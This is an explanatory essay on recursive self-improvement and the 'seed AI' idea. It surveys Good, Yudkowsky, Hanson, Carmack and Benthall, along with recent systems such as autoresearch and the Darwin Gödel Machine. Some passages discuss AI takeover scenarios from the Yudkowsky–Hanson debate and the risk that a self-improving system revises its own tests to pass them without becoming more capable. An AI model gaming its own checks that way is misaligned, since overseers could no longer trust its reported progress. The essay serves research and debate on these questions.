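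Mahoney had considered tests of this kind in 2008. He suggested problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, and chess matches in which a program plays a modified copy of itself and the loser is deleted. He saw that chess would stop being useful once the programs had solved it. He also objected that nobody had proved factoring to be hard, and that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. The last objection seems too strong, because anyone who can multiply two large primes can produce a factoring problem. A self-improving program only needs problems that it can't yet solve, and it can identify those by attempting them.

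Zenil and colleagues see a greater difficulty in open-ended improvement, where the tests may also have to change. A system that revises its own tests might make them easier to pass without becoming more capable. Using a second model as the judge may not solve this, because the two could share the same errors. In what they describe as an exploratory comparison of 26 language models, departures from the reference predictions had a correlation of 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models in different families. They say it would count against their view if a system that only learns to match its own outputs kept making discoveries, in changing fields, that outside checks confirmed.

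### Facts that have to be observed

Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and locks the record in a room. A closed program can print every possible record, but it can't determine which one is in the room. By the log n argument, its millionth version can contain only about 30 bits more information about the record than its first version, up to a constant. Making the program faster or better at mathematics does not raise this limit.

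Yudkowsky illustrates the same limit with the universe. If the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down, a program of about that length could in principle simulate everything that ever happens, including all of Earth's history. But locating Earth in the simulation would take vastly more than 500 bits. An observer could get some of those bits about its location by looking at the real stars.

Even a small amount of reading provides far more information than a closed program can gain by rewriting itself. At Chinchilla's compression rate for Wikipedia, a book of a million characters contains about 640,000 bits. A closed program would have to rewrite itself about 2^640,000 times before its version number could take that many bits to write, and those bits would contain no information about the book. McCabe considers the issue moot for real devices because their input is so complex.

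But a more capable program can learn more from each observation. In the experiment by Zenil and colleagues, a program that received true bits from random positions took an average of 7.25 rounds to find the rule, counting each failure as 15 rounds. When it requested the bit on which the most plausible rules differed most, it took an average of 5.04 rounds and found all 48 rules.

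## Whether short training code is a small self-improving seed

A small self-improving seed would be a short program that needs little from outside and improves itself. Training code is short, but it needs a large corpus and a great deal of computing power, and it never changes itself. For example, a thousand training steps change the weights of Karpathy's microgpt but not its 200 lines of Python.

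People disagree about whether the idea of a small self-improving seed still holds. Some think it does, because a short program can lead to something very capable. Others think it doesn't, because most of the capability comes from data and hardware that the program cannot supply. A third view is that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, but the working seed is a large trained model with a small amount of code around it.

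### Where the idea came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

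Good expected his starting machine to be large, with a vast artificial neural network. He put the cost of simulating a whole brain at about $100 billion, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. The machine would also rely on the outside world, learning from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and instructing it would resemble instructing a child. It would have to handle ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and it might as well have a large information-retrieval system to consult. It could then improve itself by "acquiring new equipment".

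One part of Good's plan does resemble short training code. He thought the designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely handle meaning if they chose its parameters correctly. So the designers could leave much of the content to learning, even though the machine would be huge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. In his 2002 account, he distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak form, a process that stays the same adds to a growing store of results. Human culture is an example, because each discovery makes further discoveries easier, though human brains have hardly changed. In the strong form, the results also improve the process that produces them.

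By this definition, ordinary training is weak self-improvement. What a network has already learned can make further learning easier, but the rule for adjusting its weights doesn't change during training.

Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement would start to help a seed AI only once it already had some general intelligence, and that until then its programmers would make nearly all the improvements. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry gives a simpler version that is closer to a tiny seed, in which the first program probably has minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by rewriting its code many times. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in *strong and weakly self improving processes* that many of his opinions had changed since 2002.

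### How short the starting program could be

John Carmack, the programmer known for the games Doom and Quake, estimated in a 2022 interview (*John Carmack*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, not millions. AGI here means an AI able to do any job that a person can do through a computer. He thought one person could conceivably write the code. He also bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

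At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 16 million bits. That is six times the length of nanochat, but still tiny compared with the weights of a large model.

Carmack expected the code to be short but to need a lot from outside. His estimate assumed that the insights would be combined with large numbers of GPUs, the chips used to train networks, and with data that everyone can access. He expected the result to resemble a young child with learning disabilities at first, and many engineers and teachers would then have to educate it. He also rejected the idea of a fast takeoff, in which an AI suddenly improves itself and takes over the world.

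Clark (2022) posted Carmack's estimate to a mailing list in *The code for AGI will be simple*. Another member, Telmo Menezes, replied that a few lines of Python depend on decades of earlier work, and asked how many lines the Linux kernel has. This objection has little force as a point about complexity, because most of that infrastructure is only a convenience, but it is stronger against the picture of a lone programmer, who would need the infrastructure's speed to finish training within a lifetime.

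A more abstract argument is meant to put an upper limit on the complexity of any superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Imagine a program that goes through all possible programs, shortest first, and tests each one on hard questions until it finds one that answers them well. The questions need answers that are easy to check, and each candidate gets a limited time. Such a search program might well fit into a megabyte, or 8 million bits. The program it finds can be at most slightly more complex than the search program itself.

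This shows that a superintelligence could have a short description, provided that one exists and that the questions can identify it, but it doesn't provide a way to build one. If the shortest program that passes is 100,000 bits long, the search must first go through about 2^100,000 shorter programs. The search program doesn't improve itself along the way, and the candidates it has already tried don't make the next one any more likely to be better.

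The limit also depends on what the questions cover. A program could answer every question about mathematics without containing any information about Earth. To find one that answers questions about history, the search would need historical facts to check the answers against, and those facts would make the search program longer. Finding a superintelligence that shares human values might require an even longer test. One suggested upper limit is the total information in all human brains, but that leaves out the instructions for inferring people's values from their brains, which nobody knows how to write.

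### The genome and the brain

Human biology seems to offer a real example of a small seed. Mahoney compared the 10^7 bits of genetic information with the 10^9 bits a brain can learn, which it stores in 10^15 synapses. The genome corresponds to training code, the learned content to the information in trained weights, and the synapses to the weights file.

The ratio of 1 to 100 depends heavily on the figure for the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it takes about 6 billion bits to write out. Mahoney's figure is less than 0.2% of that. A figure below 6 billion makes sense because much of the genome is repetitive and much of the rest has little to do with learning, but nobody knows the right number. If the whole genome counted, it would contain six times as much information as Mahoney thinks the brain learns.

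Even with Mahoney's figure, the genome is evidence only that the starting program can be short. A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. A child then needs years of food, experience and contact with other people, and would not learn to speak without ever hearing language. The resulting brain doesn't rewrite its genome. Evolution does change genomes, but the selection comes from outside, through how well whole organisms survive and reproduce in their surroundings.

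Mahoney also concluded from these numbers that people should be able to understand their own code, because a brain that can learn 10^9 bits has room for the 10^7 bits that specify it. Having room for the code is not enough, since biologists have read the human genome and still can't explain from it how the brain works. The comparison is more useful for language models, because a model that contains 10^11 bits can hold 10^5 bits of training code a million times over, and people wrote that code to be readable. The model can learn how training code works from the manuals, research papers and published programs in its corpus.

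### Data and hardware that the program cannot supply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intelligence explosion with a simple formula, in which the growth rate of a system's intelligence, I, equals the effort put into improving it, O, divided by its resistance to improvement, R:

dI/dt = O/R.

A more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself. If its effort O equals its intelligence I while R stays at 1, I grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 units of time. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that R might rise too, for example because the system finds the easy improvements first. If R equals I + 1, the growth rate is 0.5 when I is 1, 0.9 when I is 9 and 0.99 when I is 99. There is no explosion in this case because the rate never exceeds 1.

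To find out how R behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. In his model, an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis before it sees any data, then revises these probabilities as data arrive. It can improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate the revisions more accurately, but only until they are exact. It can calculate them faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better initial probabilities, but it has no basis for choosing them without data. Finally, it can get more informative data, which requires interacting with the world.

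Benthall concludes that a system cannot explosively improve its predictive ability merely by rewriting its own algorithms. It would mainly need better data and faster hardware, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings.

Training code fits this description well. Without its file of names, microgpt has nothing to learn from, and no rewriting of the 200 lines would reveal which names people give their children. But Benthall's limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system close to them. AlphaZero started so far below the best possible play that it could go from random moves to superhuman Go without any new data. A program might likewise run a thousand times faster on the same chips before it reached the hardware limit. Benthall says his reasoning is "not a decisive argument" against the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

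### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 about how much an AI could achieve with a few good ideas. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky criticized plans to build AI without understanding how intelligence works. One plan was to enter an enormous number of common-sense facts into a computer. Another was to run simulated evolution with enough computing power, which he agreed would eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He compared these plans to alchemy before chemists understood atoms. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that you can master them only by mastering the details.

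Hanson called the most basic and least modular features of a system its architecture, and its many small, separable features its content. He thought AI systems would improve mostly by accumulating content, which developers would share, so no single project would get far ahead of the others. If twenty deep insights into architecture each doubled a system's effectiveness, they would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world.

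In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson summed up the view he was attacking as a box in a basement that hardly knows anything but soon takes over the world because somebody wrote the right code and turned it on. His counterexample was Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Its improvements slowed and then stopped, and Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat had since spent about fifteen years putting knowledge into a second system, Cyc, which had not taken off either.

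In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team would build an AI from a few key insights, and the AI would then absorb a great deal of existing knowledge from the internet. He rejected the idea that it would have to gather this knowledge slowly, as part of the wider economy.

Both men agreed that a compact object could be extremely powerful. An audience member asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could be enough to take over today's world. Hanson had no doubt that it could, and thought a phone-sized one probably could too. The two men disagreed about how anyone would come to have such an object.

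Language models are evidence for Hanson's position on the amount of content. In the earlier example with round numbers, the code supplies at most one millionth of the trained model's complexity. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better*, a later discussion of the debate, includes the judgment that Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with using more resources.

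But Hanson's account of how the content would arrive has held up less well. He imagined separable pieces that developers could exchange. According to the same discussion, two language models have hardly any way to exchange knowledge directly. One model can train on the other's outputs, but nobody can copy a set of facts from one network's weights to another's the way they could copy a file. Training on web text is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a program that absorbs existing knowledge in bulk. The training programs are also short, as he expected, although they run in data centers rather than in a basement.

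### Progress from code, data and computing power

Counting bits shows where a model's information comes from, but not how much each ingredient has contributed to progress. Changing a few hundred bits of training code can halve the compute needed for training, while adding a billion bits of text may make almost no difference.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the contributions of algorithms and computing power from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Even so, they concluded that growth in computing power had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

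Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to trace the algorithmic gains to particular inventions. They removed inventions one at a time from small models and found that the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold total. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from an older type of network to transformers, whose advantage grows with computing power. The same code change may therefore improve efficiency far more in a large data center than on a small machine, so progress can't be divided neatly between code and computing power. Better data are also hard to separate from better code in such estimates, because both let a model reach the same performance with less computation.

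AI companies make a similar calculation when they plan. Willison (2026) transcribed a video for investors in which Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes "compute multipliers". If training a model takes 100 units of computing power, a fourfold improvement in efficiency reduces this to 25. The company could instead use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have taken 400. Multipliers combine, so two fourfold improvements would make training 16 times as efficient.

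Improvements to training code can be very short, so the limit on how much complexity a closed program can gain does not rule them out. But they work by making computing power more effective, so they are useless without it. Someone with the best training code and one personal computer could not train a leading model.

### Trained models that revise code

Trained models now revise training code, which doesn't revise itself. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits a training script of about 630 lines. At 40 characters a line, the script is about 200,000 bits. The agent makes a change, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the new model predicts unseen text better than the previous best. In about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes to Karpathy's nanochat code and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time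 needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The script is short enough to be a seed, and it does get better. But the agent that improves it runs on a large commercial language model of unpublished size. If that model contains about 10^11 bits, it is half a million times as complex as the script. The five-minute test also depends on text from outside the script.

Programmers had already been doing this kind of work by hand in a contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, where they compete to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In 2025, researchers at Meta used the contest to test AI agents. They gave each agent the script behind one record and asked it to match the next. The agents struggled, even with detailed hints about what the programmers had changed. Less than a year later, the agent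 in Karpathy's project was finding useful changes without such hints.

AI systems have also sped up the training of large models. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and tests each change automatically. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that it had made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve scored the changes by measured running time. The language models that proposed them were versions of Gemini, so the system helped to train its own successors, but the saving was small and people had designed the training process.

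The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to a program that rewrites itself. It starts with a simple coding agent, made of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent changes its own Python code to produce a new version, which then attempts a set of programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, from which the system chooses the next one to modify. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own solutions. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

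The language model's weights did not change during any of this. The Python code that rewrites itself is short, as a seed should be, but it can do so only because the much larger trained model can already write programs. The same code would never produce a useful edit if the model's weights were untrained, while the trained model could still make progress with different Python code of a similar kind.

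Suppose you sent a single file to people who had plenty of computers but knew nothing about Earth. The training script alone would give them a program with nothing to learn from. Adding the 12.5 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example would give them a system that could explain the script, suggest improvements and write tests for them. The seed would still be small in the sense that the file would fit on a memory card, but making it would have taken a data center and the writings of millions of people.

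This supports the view that the working seed is a large trained model with a short program around it. Good and Yudkowsky originally described something similar. Good's machine was an expensive neural network that people taught through language, and Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would begin only after people had built something fairly intelligent.

### The need for an outside score

In each of these cases, something other than the model's own assessment determines whether a change is an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found the same pattern in a survey of 1,250 papers. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also change the standard. Almost all the papers study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and people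 who check the results.

Chen and colleagues rank the scores from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's own assessment, and find that the most reliable scores produce the strongest results. An earlier study they discuss found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. Most new systems therefore connect the model to a program that can check its work. Chen and colleagues say this has made the field's systems more reliable but somewhat less autonomous.

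An outside score can contain little information. In autoresearch, each experiment gives the agent a yes or no and a number, perhaps 20 bits in all, so 700 experiments provide about 14,000 bits, which is tiny compared with the weights of the model that reads the results. A seed made of a trained model and a short program could therefore keep improving its code for a long time with very little further outside information, as long as it had enough computing power to run the experiments.

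Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues note that a score can show whether an attempt succeeded but not whether the goal was worth pursuing. In Karpathy's project, a person chose the goal of lower loss, the five-minute limit and the instructions for the agent.

### How much AI research AI systems do

The largest AI companies now use their models to do much of the work of building the next ones. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software. But writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic still saw choosing which problems matter as a bottleneck.

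According to the video that Willison transcribed, adapting Anthropic's software to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Willison also reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending indicates how much researchers use the agents but doesn't measure what the agents achieve.

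One decision by Anthropic shows that it considers the trained model the most important part of the system for self-improvement. In June 2026, it announced that its new models would give less effective help to outsiders developing leading language models, because recent models could speed up their own development. The restriction would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not have been told when it applied. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers protested. General training code has been public for years, so restricting the trained model makes sense only if the model adds something that the code alone does not.

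These systems improve themselves more strongly than ordinary training does, because a better model can improve the code, data and experiments that produce the next model. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether each improvement reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next, which Yudkowsky compared to climbing a ladder. Brown expects that Claude will discover compute multipliers entirely by itself in the future, and that their number will grow faster and faster as a result. Bostrom's formula allows for this, but it also allows for Benthall's case, in which improvements become harder to find as quickly as the system gets better at finding them. Claude's share of Anthropic's code gives some idea of how much of the effort (O in the formula) comes from AI, but not of how fast the difficulty of improvement (R) is rising.
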